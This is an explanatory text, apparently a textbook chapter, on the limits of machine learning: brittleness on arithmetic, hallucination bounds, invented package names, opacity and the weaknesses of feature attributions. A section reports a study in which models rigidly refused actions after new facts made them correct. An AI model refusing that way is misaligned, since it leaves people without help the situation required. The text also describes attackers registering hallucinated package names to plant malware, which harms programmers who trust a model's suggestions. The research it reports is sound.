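GPT-OSS had solved all 732 selected problems in their original form, but it solved only 87.8% of them with new numbers. Part of this 12-point drop could be luck, because a model that solves a problem once may fail on a second try even if nothing changes. If the selected problems were no harder for GPT-OSS than average, luck would explain at most about 6 of the 12 points. The new numbers may explain the rest, but faulty problems may too, because software did most of the checking.

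The other two models probably lost more than the table shows, because problems that GPT-OSS can solve are likely to be easier than average. On two collections of shorter problems, all three models got 96% to 100% right after the numbers changed. The weakness therefore appears in longer, more varied problems, not in all arithmetic. Stronger models are available, and a model that can run code could avoid many calculation errors.

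In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) lengthened 50 problem templates based on GSM8K by adding one to six clauses, each contributing another number to the final sum. All ten models they tested became less accurate as the number of clauses grew, including those tuned for mathematics. A common mistake was to leave out a number or count it twice. All ten were open-source, so the experiment does not cover the leading commercial models.

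Such a decline is hard to interpret because a longer problem offers more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve 97% of three-step problems but only 91% of nine-step ones, even if its method is sound. Zhao and colleagues have better evidence of an unsound method from very small networks, with about 10 million parameters, that they trained to sort four numbers. These networks sometimes combined digits from two different numbers. They did this in 6.6% of cases when two of the digit comparisons pointed in opposite directions and in 3.6% when they agreed, although the problems were equally long. This suggests a mechanism that could also operate in larger models, but doesn't show that it does.

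### Safety judgements when circumstances change

In a harder kind of test, a small addition to the input reverses the right answer. A language model that manages a company's computers might have learned to wait for approval before it stops a program. If the input also shows that the program is encrypting the company's files, the right answer is to stop it immediately, because waiting lets it encrypt more of them.

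For *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) built 351 pairs of multiple-choice questions about such dilemmas. The two questions in a pair offered the same actions, but one included a short update that changed which action was best. They then calculated how often a model that answered correctly without the update gave the same answer with it. They did the same for everyday questions unrelated to safety.

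| Model | Kept the old answer, safety questions | Kept the old answer, everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Average of all 12 models | 32.4% | 15.1% |

The smallest model did worst, but size and general ability do not explain the other differences. Qwen3, a fairly small open-weight model, adapted more often than any of the four commercial models. The models seldom overlooked the new facts. Choi and Kwon examined 121 failures in which models had explained their choices, and every explanation from ten of the eleven models took those facts into account. In 76% of the failures, the model refused that type of action whatever the circumstances.

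Some of this rigidity may be deliberate. A deployed model usually cannot verify an urgent message, and attackers can invent emergencies to get past its safety training, so a developer might accept some wrong refusals to prevent more attacks. Part of the gap would then be a design choice, which more data or parameters would not necessarily change. Developers have also released stronger models since this test, and its results do not show how those models would balance wrong refusals against successful attacks.

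### False statements without any shift

A language model can also give false answers to questions from the same source as its training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a lower bound on the rate of such hallucinations, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) extended the analysis. Their results hold even if every statement in the training text is true.

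The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which cannot be worked out from other facts:

1. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there exactly once. This share is the singleton rate, $sr$.
2. By a result of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the singleton rate estimates how likely the next statement from the same source is to concern someone whose birthday has not appeared at all. Here that is about 20%.
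3. For these people the model can only guess, and it will be right about once in 365 tries.
4. A calibrated model makes specific claims about as often as its training text does. It therefore gives birthdays for these people too, and nearly all of them are wrong.

In simplified form, the bound on the error rate is

$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \delta - r(N)$$

where $|E|$ is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), $\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated, and $r(N)$ approaches zero as the number of training statements $N$ grows. With plenty of data and a well-calibrated model, the bound in the example is close to 20%. The errors fall mainly on people whose birthdays never appear in the text. Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many others are missing.

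The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. More text lowers the bound only if it repeats facts that were rare before, and a larger web crawl also adds new people who are mentioned once.

The usual reply is that a model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" about everyone it has no information on. But people seldom write that they don't know a birthday, so such a model is no longer calibrated to its training text. $\delta$ is then large, and the bound no longer guarantees any errors. The theorem therefore applies to models that imitate text closely, and developers can train a finished product to behave differently.

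Kalai and colleagues accept this and blame the way benchmarks are scored for much of the problem. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects to score

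$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is only 60% sure does better to abstain.

Abstaining leaves the question unanswered. It also requires the model to detect which facts it lacks, and if the model gets this wrong, it will either guess or withhold a correct answer.

### Invented software packages

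Programmers often install ready-made packages from public registries, and language models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and upload malware under it, which a programmer who trusts the model will then install.

A study of 16 models from 2023 and 2024 had found that 5.2% of the package mentions by commercial models and 21.7% of those by open-source models were invented. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the names against the live registries for Python and JavaScript:

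| Model | Invented share of package mentions |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |

The open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, now matches the commercial ones. But the best of the older models, GPT-4 Turbo, already had a rate of 3.6%, so the best result hardly changed in about two years. The comparison may even overstate the new models' improvement. Churilov's earlier figures fell by about a fifth when he corrected them, mainly because they had counted correct code as wrong when a package's import name differed from its registered name. He did not correct the older study's figures in this way.

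The evidence that the open-source gap has disappeared is also limited, because Churilov tested only one large open-weight model. Smaller ones may still invent many more names. Not all the commercial models were their makers' strongest, either. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, ran with minimal reasoning and returned no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts.

All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so switching to another company's model offers limited protection. Of these names, 54 differ by a single character from a real package's name. About 1% of all the invented names were registered within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

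Package names, like birthdays, can't be deduced with certainty, but they are on a public list that software can check instantly. A coding tool that looked up each name before suggesting it could eliminate most of these errors without a better model, although it would miss a name that an attacker had already registered.

### Which limits have moved

Scale has widened the range of inputs that training data covers. The older image models were trained without drawings, but CLIP's training data includes many of them. A pneumonia model trained on records from a thousand hospitals would probably encounter fewer unfamiliar cases than one trained on records from two, and would therefore harm fewer patients.

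Larger models and broader data do not remove the basic limit, because many functions can fit the same data however large the dataset or model is. Data collected today cannot include a bacterium that becomes resistant next year or a scanner that nobody has built yet. A larger model can look up recorded facts and abstain on the rest, but it cannot learn an unrecorded birthday from more text.

Sensitivity to typos, new numbers and changed circumstances is a weaker kind of limit, because it is a tendency of particular models and no theorem requires it to persist. None of these tests included the strongest models now available. The results are a good reason to check a new model for the same weaknesses before relying on it, but they do not show that it has them.

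Broader training data has also made it harder to tell which inputs fall outside it. Developers who train a model on two hospitals' X-rays can list the scanners and patient groups missing from their data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had to label thousands of images and train classifiers to separate drawings from photographs in a web-scale collection. Nobody has done the equivalent work for most other categories, so a user often cannot tell whether a model succeeds on an unusual input because of a general ability or because its training data contained similar examples.

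## What makes a learned model opaque

The doctor may get no useful answer when she asks why the pneumonia model gave her patient a probability of 0.8. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three reasons, some of which have nothing to do with learning. The owner may keep the model secret, the reader may lack the training to understand it, or the procedure, which fits thousands of variables at once, may not match the way people reason.

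### Secrecy, lack of training and mismatch

COMPAS, a risk score that American courts have used in parole and bail decisions, is opaque because its formula is secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, explains that experts designed the score without machine learning, and that people could probably read it if the company published it. They would then see that it does not include how serious the current charge is. Many judges may not know about this omission. A defendant without the training to read a published formula could ask an expert to explain it.

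Two of Burrell's sources of opacity, secrecy and technical illiteracy, affect hand-written software, such as a tax calculator, as much as they affect learned models. Only the third, the mismatch between how a model computes and how people reason, fits the definition of opacity as an inability to understand a model even with full access to it. Suppose the first layer of a network has 100 neurons, each connected to all 50,176 brightness values of an X-ray. At one multiplication a second, an expert would need 58 days of nonstop work to get through that layer for one patient, and she would end up with 100 unlabelled numbers. A large hand-written program may also be too long for one person to follow, but programmers wrote its rules for reasons they could state. Gradient descent sets a parameter to a value because that lowers the average loss, and there may be no other reason for it.

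### What it means to understand a model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objects to calling a type of model "interpretable" without saying in what sense. He distinguishes three:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and step has a plain meaning.
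- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand how the training procedure behaves, for instance whether it always arrives at the same solution.

People usually consider linear models and decision trees readable and neural networks opaque. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, ending at a leaf that holds the answer. The table compares a large linear model and a large tree with a very small network.

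| Model | Can a person work through it? | Do the parts have a plain meaning? | Do people understand the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with 10,000 features | No, one prediction takes up to 10,000 multiplications | Yes, if the features do | Largely, since standard methods reach a single best solution if there are enough data |
| Decision tree with 500 leaves | Not all 499 questions at once, but one prediction takes about nine if the tree is balanced | Yes, each question can be put in words | Partly, since each step is simple but the usual methods can miss the best tree |
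| Network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output | Yes, it has 11 parameters | Not necessarily | No, there is no general guarantee |

Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently readable, because large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Of these models, a person can work through only the compact network completely.

Plain meanings can also mislead. Lipton notes that the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who reads the weight as the vaccine's effect could get its direction wrong. A doctor who works through all 11 parameters of the small network will get the same 0.8 as the computer but may learn nothing about her patient.

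### Why training does not produce readable parts

Training lowers a network's average loss, which contains no term for readability. Two versions of a network that make the same predictions have the same loss, even if people could read only one of them.

Suppose one neuron records whether an X-ray shows a shadow ($s$) and another whether it shows a chest tube ($t$). A second version of the network stores $0.71(s-t)$ in one neuron and $0.71(s+t)$ in the other, so each neuron responds to both the shadow and the tube. The next layer can still recover $s$ by adding the two values and multiplying by 0.71, and $t$ by subtracting the first value from the second and multiplying by 0.71, so the predictions need not change. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation of this kind to show that neurons can look mixed although the network has lost no information.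 The two versions are equivalent only if the next layer receives the values directly. If a nonlinear function is applied to each neuron first, one version can work better than the other.

Developers can add a penalty for complexity to the loss, so this source of opacity is a tendency of present methods. Another source, which researchers call superposition, is harder to remove because it can improve the predictions. In superposition, a layer records more properties of the input than it has neurons. Researchers call these properties "features", although they need not be features of the raw input.

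The smallest example from Shi and colleagues puts two features into one number. Suppose that a metal token ($f_1 = 1$ if present, 0 if not) and a chest tube ($f_2$) each appear in 1% of X-rays, independently of each other. The network stores

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

A later layer interprets a positive $h$ as a token and a negative $h$ as a tube. This is right unless both are present, which happens in one X-ray in 10,000. Then $h$ is zero, and the network misses both. The expected squared error is $2 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0002$. If the network stored only the token and treated the tube as always absent, the error would be 0.01, which is fifty times as large. Storing both features in $h$ has no advantage if each occurs in half of all X-rays.

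A model can represent three features with two numbers by giving the features directions 120 degrees apart. When an X-ray contains only one of the features, the reading for that feature is 1 and the readings for the other two are −½, so discarding negative readings gives the right answer. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel and both numbers are zero, just as they are for an X-ray with none of the features.

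Superposition makes a network harder to study as well as to read. In the two-feature example, a linear readout of $h$ can account for at most half the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. A researcher who used only a linear readout could wrongly conclude that the network barely records the tube.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn superposition, representing more features than they have neurons, but called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In a large trained network nobody knows the features in advance, so researchers have to estimate them with tools such as sparse autoencoders. Neurons that respond to several features don't prove superposition, because they also occur when the feature directions are simply rotated relative to the neurons.

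### Whether every simple explanation must be wrong

Better training might produce more readable networks, but Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that some opacity would always remain. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(f)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function $f$. It runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a model $f$ is a simpler function $g$ that stands in for it.
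2. People can understand $g$ only if $K(g)$ is below some limit $k$.
3. If $g$ gave the same output as $f$ on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$.
4. Therefore, if $K(f)$ is above the limit, every explanation that people can understand differs from the model on at least one input.

The reasoning is valid, and Rudin makes the same point without the mathematics by noting that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. But the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the one input that the simpler explanation gets wrong may never occur. Suppose a classifier follows the rule from the red-pixel example, "cat or dog, reversed if the pixel is not red". The explanation "it tells cats from dogs" is simpler, and it is never wrong as long as that pixel is red in every photo. Cases like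 this contradict the version of the result that Rao states for average error. The explanation would still fail on the first photo where the pixel was yellow, when its users would most need a correct one.

A large network can compute a function with a low $K(f)$. A network with a million parameters that adds two numbers without error computes the same function as a one-line program, and "it adds the numbers" fully describes its outputs. No general procedure can calculate $K(f)$, so people often cannot tell whether a short description exists.

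The definition of an explanation in step 1 is also too narrow, because the doctor asked about one patient, not the whole model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. If the software rejects every such paper, this explanation is short and exactly true, though incomplete because it doesn't cover other papers. Rao accepts that explanations of a limited region can be much simpler than explanations of the whole model.

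A short reason of this kind does not always exist. If a model flags patients who have an odd number of symptoms from a list of 20, changing any one symptom reverses the answer, so the only sufficient reason for a decision is the status of all 20 symptoms.

Step 2 assumes that program length measures how hard a task is for people, which is often false. A short program can work out whether the millionth digit of pi is odd, but nobody can do it in their head. A price list with 10,000 unrelated entries needs a long program, but anyone can look up a price in it. Difficulty for people should be measured by experiment. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did this by giving people formulas and counting how often they correctly answered multiple-choice questions about the output.

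Rao also shows how quickly a table that explains a model can grow with the number of inputs. Take a model whose inputs run from 0 to 1 and whose output never changes by more than the distance between two inputs. A table that divides the input space into equal cells and gives one output per cell can keep the error within 0.1 with 5 cells for one input. For ten inputs, the same construction uses about 1.1 trillion cells. Tables are therefore a poor way to explain such a model, but some models of this kind have much shorter explanations. A weighted sum of ten inputs can be just as smooth, and ten weights and a constant describe it exactly.

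### Which questions are hard to answer exactly

Even when a short, true reason exists, somebody has to find it. Barceló and colleagues studied how much computation this takes for models whose features and outputs are all yes or no. In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The other labels are classes of problems for which nobody knows a fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

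| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse this decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Are these features enough to settle the decision? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that settles it? | NP-complete | Fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, believed harder still |
| With some features fixed, how many possible inputs get a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

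Some of these questions are easy to answer for a linear model. Suppose a model gives 3 points for fever, 2 for a cough, 2 for crackling sounds in the lungs and 1 for smoking, and flags patients with at least 4 points. A patient with all four has 8 points. Removing the fever leaves 5, and removing the cough as well leaves 3, so reversing the decision takes two changes. Fever and cough are also a smallest sufficient reason for the flag, since together they give 5 points regardless of the other features, and no single feature gives 4. Both answers can be found for any number of features by sorting them by their contribution and starting with the largest.

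Sorting the features does not show which ones determine a neural network's decision, because the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. To confirm that 10 of 40 binary features determine a decision, a simple search would have to try about a billion combinations of the other 30. More efficient methods can often avoid this search, but probably not for every network.

These results support the common view that neural networks are harder to explain than trees or linear models, but they don't show whether trees or linear models are easier to explain. The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find for a tree and easy for a linear model, while counting is easy for a tree and hard for a linear model. A fast method can approximate the count for a linear model, but under standard assumptions no fast method can do so for all networks.

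Barceló and colleagues stress that they analysed worst cases and single decisions, and that they do not claim to measure human understanding. A computer can quickly find the smallest change for a linear model with 10,000 features, even though no person could follow the model. A particular trained network may also be much easier to analyse than the worst case. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extend this research to other types of model.

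### Readable models instead of explanations

Rudin wants developers of models for high-stakes decisions to avoid opacity by training models that people can understand. She calls it a myth that such models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is strongest for data tables whose columns have clear meanings, such as age or number of arrests.

Her best-known example is a list of rules that a learning algorithm called CORELS produced from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

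- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet the two have similar rates of true and false positives on the Florida data. The length of the COMPAS questionnaire also makes typing errors more likely. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, independently of each other, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

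The comparison has limited relevance to learned models because experts designed COMPAS by hand. It shows that a short list can match a long, secret questionnaire, not that it can match a neural network. Rudin also cites studies in which readable models predicted new arrests about as well as standard learning methods did. She also draws on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved performance significantly.

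To get a readable model, CORELS changes what training minimizes:

$$\text{share of training errors} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth including only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, though CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data. Rudin admits that readable models can take more computing, expertise and analyst time. For many tables of data, models may therefore remain opaque because nobody made the effort to build a readable one.

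The Rashomon set gives some reason to expect Rudin to be right in many cases, because if a great many models perform almost equally well, one of them may be short enough to read. But nothing guarantees this. In the census experiment by Aaronson and colleagues, the models with about 8 columns were five points less accurate in California than those with about 102. That is a considerable loss, but the experiment was not a fair test of Rudin's claim, because the researchers were not trying to build the best possible short model.

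Readability can be worth some loss of accuracy. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital using the model to decide whom to treat first would have put them in danger. In a readable model, a doctor could see that asthma lowers the risk score and object. Hospitals would likewise have seen that Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input if the model had been readable.

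Lipton also raises a difficulty for Rudin's position. Linear models often match neural networks only after experts have heavily processed the inputs, and in one case he cites, a linear model approached a network's performance only in this way. The weights are then easy to list, but the inputs they apply to are hard to understand. Any measurement of how much performance is lost by using a readable model therefore depends on what counts as readable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) addresses this by sorting readable models according to Lipton's three senses and limiting the depth of standard decision trees so that people can work through them. Counting a tree with 500 leaves as readable could make the loss look smaller than it is.

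The case for readable models is much weaker for images, sound and text. A single brightness value in an X-ray means nothing by itself, so people could read a short list of rules about brightness values but not make sense of it. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she expects developers can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy.

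Rudin suggests that regulators could require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable alternatives are. A hospital choosing a sepsis model could then see how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using one its doctors can read.

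## Feature attributions and what they cannot show

A hospital that keeps an opaque model can still try to explain its individual predictions, often with software that produces feature attributions. These are scores for how much each input feature contributed to an output. If a model that works from patient records puts one patient's risk of pneumonia at 0.8, the software might attribute 0.3 of that to fever and 0.1 to age. How much a doctor can conclude from these scores depends on the method used to compute them. With two of the most widely used methods, she can often conclude very little, although she could easily take the scores as an explanation of the prediction.

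### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature. If a rise of 0.1 degrees in a patient's temperature would raise the predicted risk by 0.02, the slope is 0.2 per degree. A slope describes only very small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with the function

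$$f(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x,\ 0)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if $x$ were 0.

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of a signal, such as a black image. It has three steps:

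1. Move from the baseline to the input in a straight line.
2. Measure the slope for each feature at every point along the way.
3. Average the slopes for each feature and multiply by the distance that the feature has moved.

$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

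The choice of baseline can hide features that the model relies on. The first factor in the formula is zero for any feature that has its baseline value, so a black pixel always gets a score of zero if the baseline is a black image. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a model could recognize a collapsed lung by a black region, and every pixel in that region would still get a score of zero.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among the participants. Here the participants are the features, and they join one at a time. Before a feature joins it has its baseline value, and when it joins it switches to its value in the input. Its score is the resulting change in the output, averaged over all possible orders of joining:

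$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\Big[f(x_{S \cup \{j\}}) - f(x_S)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set $S$ of features that excludes $j$. The input $x_S$ has the features in $S$ at their actual values and all others at the baseline. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. The software usually takes many baselines from the training data and averages the results.

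The calculation for two features fits in a small table. Suppose a model predicts how many injections a clinic can give as $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ is the number of doses and $x_2$ is the number of syringes. The clinic has one dose and three syringes, and the baseline is zero doses and zero syringes.

| Order of joining | Change when doses join | Change when syringes join |
|---|---|---|
| Doses, then syringes | min(1, 0) − min(0, 0) = 0 | min(1, 3) − min(1, 0) = 1 |
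| Syringes, then doses | min(1, 3) − min(0, 3) = 1 | min(0, 3) − min(0, 0) = 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ |

Integrated Gradients gives the doses a score of 1 and the syringes 0, because there are fewer doses than syringes all along the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function and numbers, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. But a manager deciding what to buy needs to know that a second dose would allow a second injection and a fourth syringe would change nothing. Equal scores may divide the credit fairly, but she could not use them to decide.

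Computing exact Shapley values takes 4 evaluations of the model for two features and about a million for 20, so software usually samples the feature combinations.

SHAP also comes in two versions, which differ in how they fill in the features that have not yet been added. The common version takes their values from other patients, regardless of the present patient's other features. The version that Lundberg and Lee originally defined uses only values that fit the features already fixed. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two generally give different results when features depend on each other. Suppose a model uses only feature 1, feature 2 is an exact copy of it, and both are 0 or 1 with even odds. For an input where both are 1, the common version gives feature 1 a score of ½ and the unused copy 0. The original version gives each of them ¼,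 because knowing either one is enough to predict the model's output. The common version avoids crediting an unused feature, but to do so it has to run the model on inputs where the two features differ, which never occur.

### Completeness and linearity

Much of the appeal of SHAP and Integrated Gradients comes from properties that mathematicians can prove about them. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output on the baseline:

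$$\sum_{j} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

In the clinic example, ½ + ½ and 1 + 0 both equal the one injection that needs explaining. A method is linear if, whenever a model has the form $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$, with no interaction between features, it gives feature $j$ the same score as if $f_j$ were the whole model. (Sundararajan and colleagues use "linearity" for a different property, which concerns weighted sums of two models.) SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough.

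Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims, and they use other sets of axioms to identify the method uniquely. Such results help in choosing among methods, but a method can be the only one with a desirable set of properties and still not answer a user's question.

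A cubic function shows how completeness can get in the way. Take $f(x) = x^3 - x$, with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0. There is only one feature, so completeness leaves no choice about its score:

$$\phi = f(1) - f(0) = 0 - 0 = 0$$

The slope at 1 is $3 \times 1^2 - 1 = 2$, and raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to about 0.23. Integrated Gradients arrives at zero because the slopes run from −1 at the baseline to 2 at the input and average out. Two other models get the same score:

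| Model | Score at $x = 1$ | Slope at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x^3 - x$ | 0 | 2 |
| $x - x^3$ | 0 | −2 |
| always 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who sees only the score cannot know whether a small increase in $x$ would raise the output, lower it or leave it alone.

The score can also have the wrong sign. For $0.5x^3 - x$, the score is −0.5, while the slope is +0.5. The signs disagree for every model $ax^3 - x$ with $a$ between 1/3 and 1, which is about 21% of cases if $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues study models of this form in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024) and prove that, for a certain range of baselines, the signs disagree in 25% to 50% of cases.

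### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Their main theorem covers every complete and linear method. A user looks at the attributions for one input and wants to decide between two hypotheses about what happens when one feature changes by up to some amount $\delta$. For instance, hypothesis 0 might be that the output stays the same, and hypothesis 1 that it rises. The theorem needs two assumptions:

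- **The feature and the baseline.** The feature can take a continuous range of values around its present one, and the baseline gives some weight to values in that range that are more than $\delta$ away. If the baseline is the training data, a single such example is enough.
- **The family of models.** It is rich enough to include models that behave in either way near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

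The user needs some rule for turning attributions into a decision. Its specificity is the probability that it accepts hypothesis 0 when that is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it accepts hypothesis 1 when that is true. Both probabilities refer to the worst case among the models that fit the hypothesis. For any rule that uses only the attributions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

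$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A perfect rule would score 1 on both. Flipping a coin scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "it rises" scores 0 and 1. Both methods reach the limit without using the model, so no rule based on the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

The proof extends what happened with the cubics:

1. Choose any behaviour near the input and any score.
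2. In a model with one feature, completeness makes the score equal to $f(x)$ minus the average output on the baseline. Leave the model as it is near the input and change its slope further away until that average gives the chosen score.
3. Linearity allows the same construction for several features, by adding up one-feature models.
4. There is therefore a model that fits hypothesis 0 and a model that fits hypothesis 1 with identical attributions. If the rule accepts hypothesis 1 with probability $q$ for one, it does so for the other, so its specificity is at most $1 - q$ and its sensitivity at most $q$.

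This limit affects two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where an applicant whom a bank has refused wants to know whether raising or lowering some feature would help. The other is the search for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect the diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite clinical trial researchers who took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit. The cubic example shows why this inference is unsafe.

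Researchers already knew that gradients fail at many tasks, as the paper notes, citing *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018). Complete and linear methods had a better reputation. Under the theorem, however, gradients do better than these methods for very small changes, because a gradient-based rule can distinguish sensitive models from insensitive ones without error.

The theorem concerns the worst model in a large family, and training may rarely produce such models, so it does not imply that most SHAP scores are misleading. A user who knew that her model was nearly linear, for instance, could infer much more from its scores. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks are usually that well behaved.

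### Experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering the origin of wines, credit approval, chess positions, proteins in bacteria and the age of shellfish, and three were image collections. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. For 20 test examples per dataset, they found the true answers by changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and running the model.

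SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. The choice of baseline affected Integrated Gradients, but both baselines that the researchers tried often did no better than chance. Three local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs near the input. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

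The results for tables are more informative than those for images, because table columns describe things that people might want to change. In the image tests each feature was a single pixel, and few users care about the effect of one pixel. An attribution map might still point to the right region of an image when its individual pixel scores are useless. The experiments support the theorem's relevance, but they used small networks and so do not establish how often attributions mislead in large deployed systems.

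### Asking the model directly

The researchers' remedy is to define the question exactly and then run the model on the changed inputs. If a loan applicant asks whether a credit score 20 points higher would help, the bank can run the model once with the higher score and see the result, without needing a theory of attribution.

A question about a whole range of changes takes more queries to answer. Suppose the bank wants to know whether the output ever rises by at least 1 point as a feature increases by up to 5 points, and it knows that the output never changes by more points than the feature does. If the output does rise that much, it must be above its starting value on at least a fifth of the range. A query at a random point in the range therefore has at least a 20% chance of revealing the effect, and 11 such queries raise that minimum to about 91%. If the feature has no effect, no query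 will falsely show one.

The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a similar test needs roughly 20,000 queries. Their calculation leaves out effects that occur only in a corner of the range, for which the same reasoning gives more than 20 million queries. They accept that more efficient methods exist but say that nobody has proved which questions researchers can reliably answer with them.

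Queries also have a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues noticed in earlier tests of attributions. An altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change simply because the input is strange. A query also shows what the model would do with a different number in its input, not what would happen to the person. A higher recorded income might get an applicant the loan without making her any more likely to repay it.

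### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Even a perfectly accurate attribution describes only one trained model. Suppose that income and savings, on a common scale, are almost equal for every applicant to a bank. One model scores applicants by 0.9 × income + 0.1 × savings, and another by 0.1 × income + 0.9 × savings. Their scores are almost identical, so they perform about equally well and belong to the same Rashomon set, but income matters more in the first model and savings in the second.

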